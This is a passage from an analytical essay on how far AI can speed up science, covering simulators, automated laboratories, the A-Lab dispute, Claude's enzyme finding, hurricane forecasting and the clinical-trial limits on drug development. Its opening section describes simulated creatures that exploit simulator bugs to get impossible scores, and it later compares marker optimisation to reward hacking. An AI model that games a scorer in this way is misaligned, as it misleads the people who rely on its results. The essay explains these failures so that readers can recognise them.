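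The order makes sense on cost, since a simulation uses no ingredients and a thousand copies can run at once. But it leaves much of the work to simulation, based on Socher's premise that you can verify anything you can simulate. If he is right, a good simulator would make chemistry almost as easy to automate as a speedrun.

### What a simulation verifies

A simulator works out what follows from a set of equations. If a simulated electrolyte carries lithium ions twice as well as the old one, that is a fact about the simulated liquid. Whether it is also true of the liquid in the bottle is a separate question, which only a measurement can answer. The two can differ for two reasons:

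simulated value − real value = calculation error + model error

Calculation error is the difference between the computer's answer and the exact solution of the equations. Model error is the difference between that exact solution and what happens in the world. A program that searches for the highest score will tend to find errors of both kinds, because some of them raise the score.

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks to swim and walk in simulated physics. He warned that any bug that leaks energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Joel Lehman, Clune and many colleagues later collected such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, simulated swimmers reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

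Some algebra shows how twitching can create energy. Suppose that a body part moves on a frictionless spring. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its speed, and ω a number that is larger for stiffer springs, which swing faster. The simplest kind of simulator moves time forward in steps of length h and calculates both new values from the old ones:

x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·ω²·x

For each unit of mass, the energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

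E_new = (1 + h²ω²)·E

A real spring of this kind would keep the same energy for ever, but the simulated one gains some at every step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the gains over ten seconds are:

| Time for one full swing | Energy after ten seconds |
|---|---|
| 6.3 seconds (ω = 1) | 1.1 times the original |
| 2.1 seconds (ω = 3) | 2.5 times |
| 0.63 seconds (ω = 10) | 21,000 times |

A programmer who tested only slow movements would hardly notice the error. A search that rewards speed moves towards the last row because the scores are highest there. Rerunning the winning design with steps half as long exposes the error. The fastest spring's energy then grows about 150-fold instead of 21,000-fold, whereas a real effect would stay much the same.

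That test detects only calculation errors. If the equations leave out the traces of water in an electrolyte, using smaller steps won't correct the omission.

Model errors can mislead a search even when none is extreme. Suppose each recipe's simulated score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the top-scoring recipe's apparent advantage then comes from error. Among 10,000 recipes, the winner would appear to be 5.4 standard deviations better than average but would really be about 2.7 better. A perfect simulator would have found one that was 3.9 better, so the flawed simulator provides about 70 percent of the possible benefit. That makes it well worth using, as long as someone measures the winning recipe before relying on its score.

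Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, calls the distance between models and the world the "reality gap". Data are scarce in many sciences, where one experiment on a protein crystal may take months and cost thousands of dollars. Simulations help to make up for the shortage but add biases of their own. Duraisamy also appeals to Gödel's proof that formal systems leave some truths unprovable, and concludes that computation alone can't discover every truth about nature. This argument is weaker, because Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that the conductivity of an electrolyte is among the unprovable truths. The practical argument for experiments doesn't depend on the theorem. Michael Faraday discovered by experiment that a changing magnetic field produces a current, decades before James Clerk Maxwell wrote the equations that predict it. A simulator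 built on the physics known before Faraday's discovery would have left the effect out.

Socher's premise therefore holds where measurements have already shown that a simulator is accurate for similar cases. Designing a slightly better version of a familiar product often meets that condition. A search for something really new tends to move beyond those cases, where the simulator's errors are most likely.

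### Turning a scientific task into a score

A machine can avoid some of these problems by testing its ideas on existing measurements. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software*, Dorfman and Brenner (2025) describe a Google system that does this. They call a program meant to maximise a score "empirical software", and a problem that such a program can solve a "scorable task".

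A scientist supplies a description of the problem, the data and the scoring rule. A language model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it to try to raise the score. The system arranges thousands of versions in a branching tree and has to choose which branch to develop next. In its simplest form, the kind of rule it uses gives each branch a priority of

average score + c × √(ln N / n)

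N is the number of attempts so far, n is the number spent on that branch, and c sets how strongly the system favours branches it has rarely tried. After 1,000 attempts, with c at 0.1, a branch with 100 attempts gets a bonus of 0.03 and a branch with five gets 0.12. The system can therefore rank a mediocre idea it has rarely tried above a good one it has tried many times.

Google tried the system on six tasks. One was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories, whose equipment and methods affect the data differently. Biologists already had nearly 300 tools for this. The system found 40 new methods that outscored the best published one. The top method combined two existing tools and scored 14 percent higher. The system also wrote 14 programs that predicted American COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official forecast, which combines the work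 of dozens of expert teams. Another of its programs solved 17 of 19 difficult integrals on which the standard numerical method had failed.

A good score means more on some of these tasks than on others. For the integrals, a correct answer is the whole goal. The single-cell score combines 13 measures, some of how well a method removes differences between laboratories and some of how well it preserves real biology. A method could do well on all 13 and still erase a rare cell type that none of them covers. In the COVID comparison, the expert teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, while Google's programs were tested retrospectively on weeks that had already passed, so it is unclear whether they would have won in real time. Even a method that produced the best forecasts every year may not explain why admissions rise.

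### A loop with robots in it

When existing data can't settle a question, researchers need new data, and robots can do a growing share of the work of producing it. Clio, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in 2022, searched for electrolytes that let batteries charge faster. A program proposed a recipe, and pumps measured out a lithium salt and three solvents and mixed them. Instruments measured how well the mixture conducted ions. A statistical model then used the result to choose the next recipe, and the process repeated.

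The statistical model predicts two numbers for every untried recipe: its likely conductivity μ, and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. One common rule is to try the recipe with the highest value of

μ + kσ

where k sets how adventurous the search is. With k at 1, a recipe with a prediction of 9.5 ± 1 comes before one with 10 ± 0.2, because it has a better chance of being excellent. The formula has the same purpose as Google's rule for choosing branches.

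Clio found six promising electrolytes with 42 experiments in two working days, about a sixth of the time a random search took on the same equipment. The researchers then put all six into small battery cells, and every cell handled fast charging better than a cell with a standard mixture of the same ingredients.

Clio was fast because it measured conductivity, which takes minutes, whereas a full cycling test takes weeks. People had chosen conductivity as a stand-in for fast charging, and tests in the cells confirmed that it was a good one. Conductivity doesn't indicate how long the batteries last, though. Most automated laboratories depend on such a quick substitute, and measurements of the substitute alone can't show whether it still tracks the property people care about.

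Laboratories also fail in ways that software doesn't. In *As we may think again*, ubadah lists problems such as clogged pipette tips, static electricity that makes powders jump between containers, and condensation that fogs sensors. One contamination can destroy weeks of work with living cells. Many expensive instruments have no digital connection, so a person has to look at a light to see whether they are on. The essay suggests that most new companies in this area start with chemistry or materials because samples are more stable and results clearer than in biology. The verifier's law predicts this pattern, though the pattern shows where people invest rather than where machines succeed.

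### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab shows the risk of an automated laboratory whose weakest part is its checker. Gerbrand Ceder and his colleagues in Berkeley, California, built it to make inorganic powders that computer calculations had predicted to be stable, and described it in Nature in November 2023.

Models trained on published papers proposed the first recipes for each target by comparing it with similar known materials. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared the measured pattern with the one predicted for the target and estimated how much of the powder was the target. If it was less than half, another program used data on the reactions from earlier experiments to propose a new recipe. In 17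 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes and, by its makers' count, produced 41 of 58 targets, all of which they described as new.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues examined each claimed success and concluded, in a 2024 paper in PRX Energy, that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automatic matches between measured and expected patterns were poor. More fundamentally, the calculations had given each kind of metal atom its own positions in the crystal. Metals of similar size often share positions at random, as magnesium and nickel do in their oxides, and many of these disordered materials were already known. The critics thought this error explained about two-thirds of the supposed discoveries.

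The predictions contained a model error of the kind that no smaller time step would reveal. They compared energies at absolute zero, where order usually wins. Heat favours disorder. For two metals in equal amounts, the advantage of complete randomness is

T × R × ln 2

for each mole of shared positions, where T is the temperature and R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. At 1,200 kelvin, a typical furnace temperature, this comes to about 6.9 kilojoules. In this simple picture, the ordered crystal is stable in the furnace only if its energy is lower than that of the random one by more than this amount.

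Ceder replied that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software had, but maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds it set out to make. The robots had planned and carried out hundreds of syntheses with little help, which was an advance in implementation. The critics had the better case on validation, because they checked whether a known, disordered crystal explained the pattern as well as the predicted one did, whereas the software measured only the fit of the predicted crystal. An ordered arrangement would usually add faint extra lines to the pattern, so the software could often have distinguished the two if it had been programmed to check for them.

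### What later systems have done

By 2025, language models had begun to design the experiments. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a system called CRESt to search for a better catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate, a simple salt. Over three months it explored more than 900 mixtures of elements and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst contained eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Cameras recorded the equipment, and when a result couldn't be reproduced, a model that interprets images suggested reasons, such as a sample a millimetre out of place.

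In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported a larger experiment on making proteins without living cells. The method combines the protein-making machinery from broken-up cells with added energy and raw materials. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the mixtures, a program rejected designs the robots couldn't carry out, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston tested the rest. In six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and lowered the cost of one protein from $698 to $422 per gram.

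That protein glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield from its brightness, and the only other number needed for the score was the price of the ingredients. Few problems in biology are so easy to score. GPT-5 had to choose about 6,000 mixtures at a time before seeing any of the results, but each choice matters much less in a round that large than it would to a chemist with 40 test cells. OpenAI and Ginkgo acknowledged that they had tested only one protein in one system, and that people still loaded the reagents and improved the procedures. Ginkgo has since sold the improved mixture, so other laboratories can try it.

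Anthropic tested Claude on designing binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, and had outside firms measure the results. Many drugs work by binding to a target in this way. Protein engineers have usually needed months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran existing open-source programs that design proteins and predict their shapes, and screened the candidates. In one version of the test, it had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of chip time, enough to run 260 graphics chips for the full 48 hours. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the targets came from recent design competitions, so that Claude couldn't rely on successful designs it had seen in training or could find online.

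Two firms made and tested the proteins, and found that Claude had produced working binders for 14 of the 15 targets. Only 22 to 35 percent of its designs bound, so most of the designs selected by computer failed in the laboratory. But a chain of only 60 amino acids can have about 10^78 sequences, and simulation reduced these to a list short enough for two firms to test. This is a realistic version of Socher's third pillar, in which laboratory tests determine which of the candidates chosen by simulation work.

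| System | Amount of testing | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab (2023) | 355 recipes | 41 new materials; critics accept none | The laboratory's own software |
| CRESt (2025) | 3,500 tests | 9.3 times the power per dollar | The group that built it |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo (2026) | Over 36,000 mixtures | Protein about 40% cheaper | Ginkgo |
| Claude's binders (2026) | Designs for 15 targets | Binders for 14 | Two outside firms |

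The last column matters more than the second. The trust formula implies that running a hundred times as many trials can't correct a checker that consistently accepts wrong results.

These results partly support Socher's fourth premise. GPT-5 and Claude are general models, and they were useful in biology without special practice at improving AI. No one has yet tested whether skill at AI research carries over to biology.

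### A discovery with no known function

Researchers can test a binder by checking whether it attaches to its target, but basic biology often begins with an observation that comes with no such test. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an undescribed enzyme system, which the company called ART, in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search by AI agents through a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Scientists gave the agents one instruction, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents then ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it, and they added new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 families of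 possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to people.

An agent found ART during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The pattern consists of 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 letters long, with a partner gene nearby. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but lacks the genes that usually accompany CRISPR.

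Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs would have missed this. Such programs sort sequences by features listed in advance, so they overlook sequences that are odd in other ways. Human experts catch some of these, but databases now double in size every four years. People had chosen the family of enzymes, but by this account the agent noticed something nobody had asked it to look for, a part of ideation that people have long considered their own.

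Much less is known about what the system does. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA. In published data from one infection, these made up to 8 percent of the virus's RNA after 15 minutes, which suggests that they have some use. The team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on those pieces of RNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reported in mid-October that the function was still unknown. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, found the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

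The credit is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

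Outsiders can't compare the two findings until Mestre publishes his. The agent's literature search couldn't have settled the matter either, because the thesis is unpublished. If the two groups found the same pattern independently, that would weaken Anthropic's claim to be first but strengthen the case that the pattern is real.

How much people guided the search depends partly on whether one counts the human expertise that went into the model and the instruction beforehand. The session transcripts don't record that expertise, though they can show which agent noticed the repeats. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a single team that works on everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six people who wrote the paper are senior molecular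 biologists, and said such systems are very good at "grunt work" under expert direction. "Grunt work" seems too dismissive of an agent that spotted an anomaly nobody had described to it, but he is right that the search began with experts who knew which enzymes were worth examining.

CRISPR's history shows how long the remaining work can take. Japanese researchers reported its odd repeats in 1987. It took another 20 years to show experimentally that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses, and five more before scientists used the system to cut DNA at chosen places. Biologists now have far better tools and will probably work out ART's function sooner, but validation is still much slower than the search. The agents produced a report every 68 minutes on average. If each report took three months to test, a laboratory would need almost five years to test the 19 reports from less than a day's searching.

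Duraisamy suspected in 2025 that generating new hypotheses might be easier than assessing them quickly. ART fits that expectation, since more agents would produce more reports but wouldn't make bacteria grow faster. Anthropic has opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area to test leads from such reports, and agents could shorten the queue of leads by ranking them and by designing experiments that rule out several explanations at once. Research taste is most valuable here because each wrong choice wastes months.

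## Large physical systems that take years to answer

A laboratory that follows a wrong lead from an AI's report loses a few months. A company that bets on the wrong drug for a slow disease can lose ten years, and a country that builds the wrong kind of fusion plant can lose more. Socher still expects his Eureka machine to move on to medicine and economics. Sceptics often reply that AI can't do much for large physical systems with long time horizons, a description that combines five different obstacles:

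- Feedback is slow, so researchers wait years to learn whether an idea worked.
- Each trial costs a lot.
- Only one copy of the system exists, and nobody can rerun it.
- Many causes interact.
- Law and ethics limit what researchers may try on people.

### Why AI forecasts hurricanes so well

AI predicts the weather very well, even though there is only one atmosphere and a small disturbance in one place can change the weather a continent away. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of that year's storms better than any other public model, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Its path forecasts also beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30 percent at five days, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones. Google DeepMind's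 *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the improvement can give people an extra day of warning.

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. A correct forecast for one storm could be luck, so the averages are better evidence. But Isaias was the Atlantic's first hurricane of the season, so the Atlantic part of Lowry's September figures came from weaker storms.

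Forecasters find out within days how good a forecast was, and they have kept the records. European scientists have reconstructed the world's weather hour by hour back to 1940. A developer can withhold any year from a model, ask for forecasts of that year and score them in seconds. Complexity still limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If small errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere twice as accurately extends the forecast by only two days.

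The table compares weather with three other cases.

| Case | Only one copy | Many causes | Costly trials | Limits on people | Feedback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecast | Yes | Yes | No | No | Days |
| Climate projection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Decades |
| COVID-19 vaccine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Months |
| Drug for a slow lung disease | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Years |

Weather and climate differ only in how long feedback takes, and so do the vaccine and the lung drug. Climatologists usually average over 30 years to separate a trend from ordinary variation. Temperature records since 1850 therefore cover more than 60,000 days of weather but only five complete 30-year periods.

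Physics makes up for much of the slow feedback from large physical systems. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 14 matched observed temperatures after adjusting for actual emissions. Slow feedback does more harm where theory is too weak to predict what will work, as in most of medicine.

Medicine can sometimes get answers quickly, as it did with the COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020 and gave more than 43,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo. The trial was expensive, and the human body is as complicated as any system in the table, but the virus was spreading so fast that the companies had a clear answer in November. There were 162 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group.

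Feedback times can also vary widely within one field. In ecology, David Schindler's group divided a Canadian lake with a plastic curtain in 1973 and added phosphorus to only one side, which turned green with algae the same summer, but a forest might take a century to respond to a change. In fusion research, DeepMind and Swiss physicists reported in 2022 that an AI trained in a simulator could control the plasma in an existing machine. Experiments on that machine last seconds, and physicists can run many in a day. But ITER, the international reactor in France, has been under construction since 2010 and will not begin its research programme before 2034. Trial and error is therefore practical for learning to control a plasma but too slow for learning to design a power plant.

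Economies are harder still. The United States had only about a dozen recessions between 1945 and 2020. Economies also react to predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on it, whereas a hurricane doesn't change course because of a forecast.

### Counting verdicts

Feedback time is the wait between trying an idea and learning whether it worked. If it lasts *t*, a period *T* allows *T*/*t* successive rounds, each of which can use earlier results. A decade is long enough for about a million five-minute training runs, but only two five-year clinical trials.

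Cost, permission and the number of copies of the system determine how many trials can run at once. If *n* trials run at once and each takes *t* years, researchers get *n* × *T*/*t* results in *T* years. A larger budget can raise *n* but not the number of rounds, *T*/*t*.

Running trials in parallel can reduce the number of rounds, but it takes more trials. For example, a researcher looking for the lowest effective dose among 1,048,576 possible levels can test one level at a time, halve the range with each result, and finish in 20 tests. To finish in two rounds, the researcher has to test 1,023 levels at once, which narrows the range to 1,024 levels, and then test another 1,023. That takes 2,046 tests, about a hundred times as many. Ginkgo's robots, which tested around 6,000 mixtures per round, could do this easily, but hospitals could not because each clinical trial needs dozens or hundreds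 of patients.

### The speed limit

Suppose that AI can speed up only part of a project. Let the whole project take one unit of time, and let *s* be the share that AI makes *k* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − *s*, and the faster part takes *s*/*k*. The project as a whole then goes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large *k* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*), the same limit that Brooks applied to programming tools.

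Take a drug project that lasts ten years, seven of which are trials that AI can't shorten, so that *s* is 0.3.

| Speed of the work outside trials | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 8.5 years | 1.18 times |
| Ten times as fast | 7.3 years | 1.37 times |
| Instant | 7 years | 1.43 times |

Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. Real drugs have similar proportions. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, quotes a cost of up to $2.6 billion and a duration of up to 15 years. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, and its partners studied how drugs fared in trials between 2011 and 2020:

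| Stage | Main purpose | Average length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety, in a small group | 2.3 years | 52.0% |
| Phase II | First signs of benefit, and the dose | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
| Phase III | Proof of benefit, in a large group | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
| Regulator's review | Permission to sell | 1.3 years | 90.6% |

The four stages take 10.5 years, which is 70 percent of 15, so the limit is again 1.43.

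This helps to explain why AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, did not transform the supply of new medicines. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman quotes its co-creator Demis Hassabis, who compared the result to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That may describe *k* fairly, but working out protein shapes was only a small part of *s*.

### Rentosertib

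The best-known drug designed with AI is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually replaces healthy lung. Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK as a likely driver of the scarring, and a generative model then proposed molecules to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development.

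Insilico chose that molecule in early 2021, then tested its safety in healthy volunteers before moving on to patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a 12-week trial in China that divided 71 patients, who continued their usual medicines, among three dosing schedules and a placebo. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest single dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

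Each group had only about 18 people. The 95 percent confidence interval was 11 to 186 millilitres for the high dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo, so chance could explain the difference. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports that the next trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks. If Insilico splits them evenly between drug and placebo, its estimates will be about three times as precise as these.

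Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose. Even if every other patient had started that day, results would come in late 2027 at the earliest, more than eight years after the search for a target began. If AI had found the molecule instantly, instead of in 18 months, patients would still have waited nearly seven years.

### Amodei's compressed century

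In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task. He accepts that intelligence may achieve little if the physical world responds slowly, data are scarce, the system is chaotic, people forbid the necessary steps, or the laws of physics rule out the goal. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

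He nonetheless expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By "powerful" he means smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at once. His argument runs as follows:

1. Roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology.
2. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
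3. Many of them, such as CRISPR gene editing, could have come years earlier.
4. Most do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not all will work the first time.

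The CRISPR example supports the third step less well than it seems to. Biologists had to find out by experiment what the repeats did, and even a cleverer biologist would have had to grow the bacteria. The fourth step is stronger because independent projects can run in parallel. Even if each takes ten years, together they can deliver a hundred results in that time, so the speed limit applies to a single drug and not to medicine as a whole.

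As for clinical trials, Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The statistics support him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard, a trial needs about

16 × (σ/*d*)²

patients in each group, where *d* is the average benefit and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A benefit of a tenth of σ takes 1,600 patients per group, and one of half of σ takes 64. A drug that works five times as well needs only a twenty-fifth of the patients, and the hospitals can recruit them sooner. Amodei's example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which won approval in nine months and, in his view, arguably should have won it in two.

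### Getting more from slow trials

Choosing better candidates would help even if no trial became shorter. Multiplying BIO's success rates for each phase gives a drug entering Phase I a 7.9 percent chance of reaching the market. Most candidates drop out early, so the average candidate spends 4.8 years in trials and review, assuming a failed phase takes as long as a successful one. That is 4.8/0.079, or about 61 years of testing for every approved drug. If better choices doubled the Phase II success rate from 28.9 to 57.8 percent, the figure would fall to 34 years, and the same amount of testing would yield 77 percent more approved drugs.

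Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics supports the idea behind them, so existing data can already improve the odds. AI's record is less clear. In a 2024 count by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I, far above the usual rate. Only 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase II, and ten trials are too few to distinguish 40 percent from the usual 29 percent. Bilodeau also doubts that the early advantage will last, and mentions a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI and that failed to get past an early trial.

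Early markers could shorten the trials themselves. These are measurements that predict a later outcome doctors care about. In the 1990s researchers established that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicts the course of the disease, which let companies test drugs in months without waiting for patients to fall ill.

Relying on a bad marker can be deadly, however. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats died more often. The drugs suppressed the beats, but when researchers later compared them with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

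Searching for drugs that improve a marker risks a form of reward hacking, because a drug can improve the marker without improving the patient's health. Amodei recognises this danger and wants markers of ageing that stay reliable when researchers optimise for them. AI can search medical records for possible markers, but showing that one is reliable takes trials that measure both the marker and the final outcome, so markers do little to speed up the first drugs of a new kind.

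Rentosertib has promising markers too. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that blood levels of proteins linked to scarring fell, though the drug's efficacy is still unconfirmed. Some estimates of biological age also improved. Griffin (2026), in *The Arising*, a doctor's newsletter, responds that "breathing and safety remain the decisive tests."

Medical records can mislead researchers who use them in place of a trial. For years they suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease, but a trial of more than 16,000 women, reported in 2002, found that hormones slightly raised the risk. The women who had chosen hormones tended to be healthier and richer to begin with. A larger set of records would have given the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. AI may be better at spotting such differences between patients, but it can't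 correct for differences that nobody recorded.

Simulation helps mainly before trials begin, because no simulator yet covers a whole patient. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, lists simulated breakthroughs that don't match reality as one of the field's failures. Chemists found zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with software that calculates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that Takeda, which owns the drug, still had to test it on nearly 3,000 patients. In one trial, it cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients by week 16, compared with 14 percent for a rival drug. Psoriasis is visible and responds within weeks, so AI should be able to improve psoriasis drugs faster than drugs for lung scarring, even if the chemistry is equally good.

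Reforming the rules could remove delays that have nothing to do with biology. Fifteen months passed between the publication of rentosertib's promising results and the first dose in the next trial. Some of that time went on planning and raising money, but simpler approvals might have shortened the wait. In 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled COVID-19 patients in ordinary hospitals with very little paperwork, and found in about three months that a cheap steroid saved lives. The result could come that quickly because the trial counted deaths within 28 days. No reform would produce a similarly quick result for a drug meant to slow ageing.

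If markers and reform together halved the seven years of trials in the ten-year project, and AI did everything else ten times as fast, the project would take 3.8 years, a 2.6-fold speedup. To finish ten times as fast, the project would have to complete all its trials in about eight months, slightly less time than the COVID-19 vaccines needed from start to approval. Amodei's tenfold figure is therefore more believable for the number of discoveries than for the time any one treatment takes to reach patients.

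### Economists on bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole of research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment and materials. If machines did all of that part infinitely well, research would go 1/(1 − ⅓) = 1.5 times as fast. Laboratories could then spend the savings on the remaining tasks, which would speed research up by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

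If AI also took over a quarter of what human researchers now do, the limit would rise to 4, and if it took over 90 percent, the limit would be 225. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, no matter how intelligent it was. These figures assume that bottlenecks are as strong as in Amdahl's law, which is close to the typical estimate from a study of hundreds of fields. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, but thinks drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly.

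His model may even overestimate how much faster a single drug could be developed. It assumes that money can speed up the remaining tasks, but more money can't shorten a 52-week trial, so the second factor of 1.5 mostly reflects running more trials. Modest gains would still make a large difference in the long run. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people would be nearly 50 times as rich after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

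Charles Jones calls these bottlenecks "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and he calculates that an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer (1/(1 − 0.02) ≈ 1.02). Large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He warns that harm may come sooner, because a misused AI needs to break only one link.

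Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American history. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises their finding that automation accounts for around half of past growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's forecasts that output will be about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come much earlier and therefore growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

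The optimists reasonably object to forecasts that rely on history. Earlier machines each did a narrow job and left the next bottleneck to people, whereas a general AI could start on that bottleneck too. The economists' forecasts could therefore be far too low for office work and software. The objection is less persuasive for clinical trials, where the bottleneck is often waiting rather than work.

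Amodei has not lowered his expectations. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. The results in mathematics and AI research make his expectations easy to believe. But even if AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel predicts, a five-year trial that starts that year will not end until 2035.

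### Could AI slow science down?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, describe a "production-progress paradox" in which the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially while progress, by many measures, has stayed level or slowed. They compare using AI to speed up production with adding lanes to a motorway when the traffic jam begins at a toll booth. They also worry about errors, and have collected more than 600 papers whose results were affected by mistakes in machine learning. AI could also help scientists refine a wrong theory for longer, as medieval astronomers might have done with software to perfect their model of planets circling the Earth.

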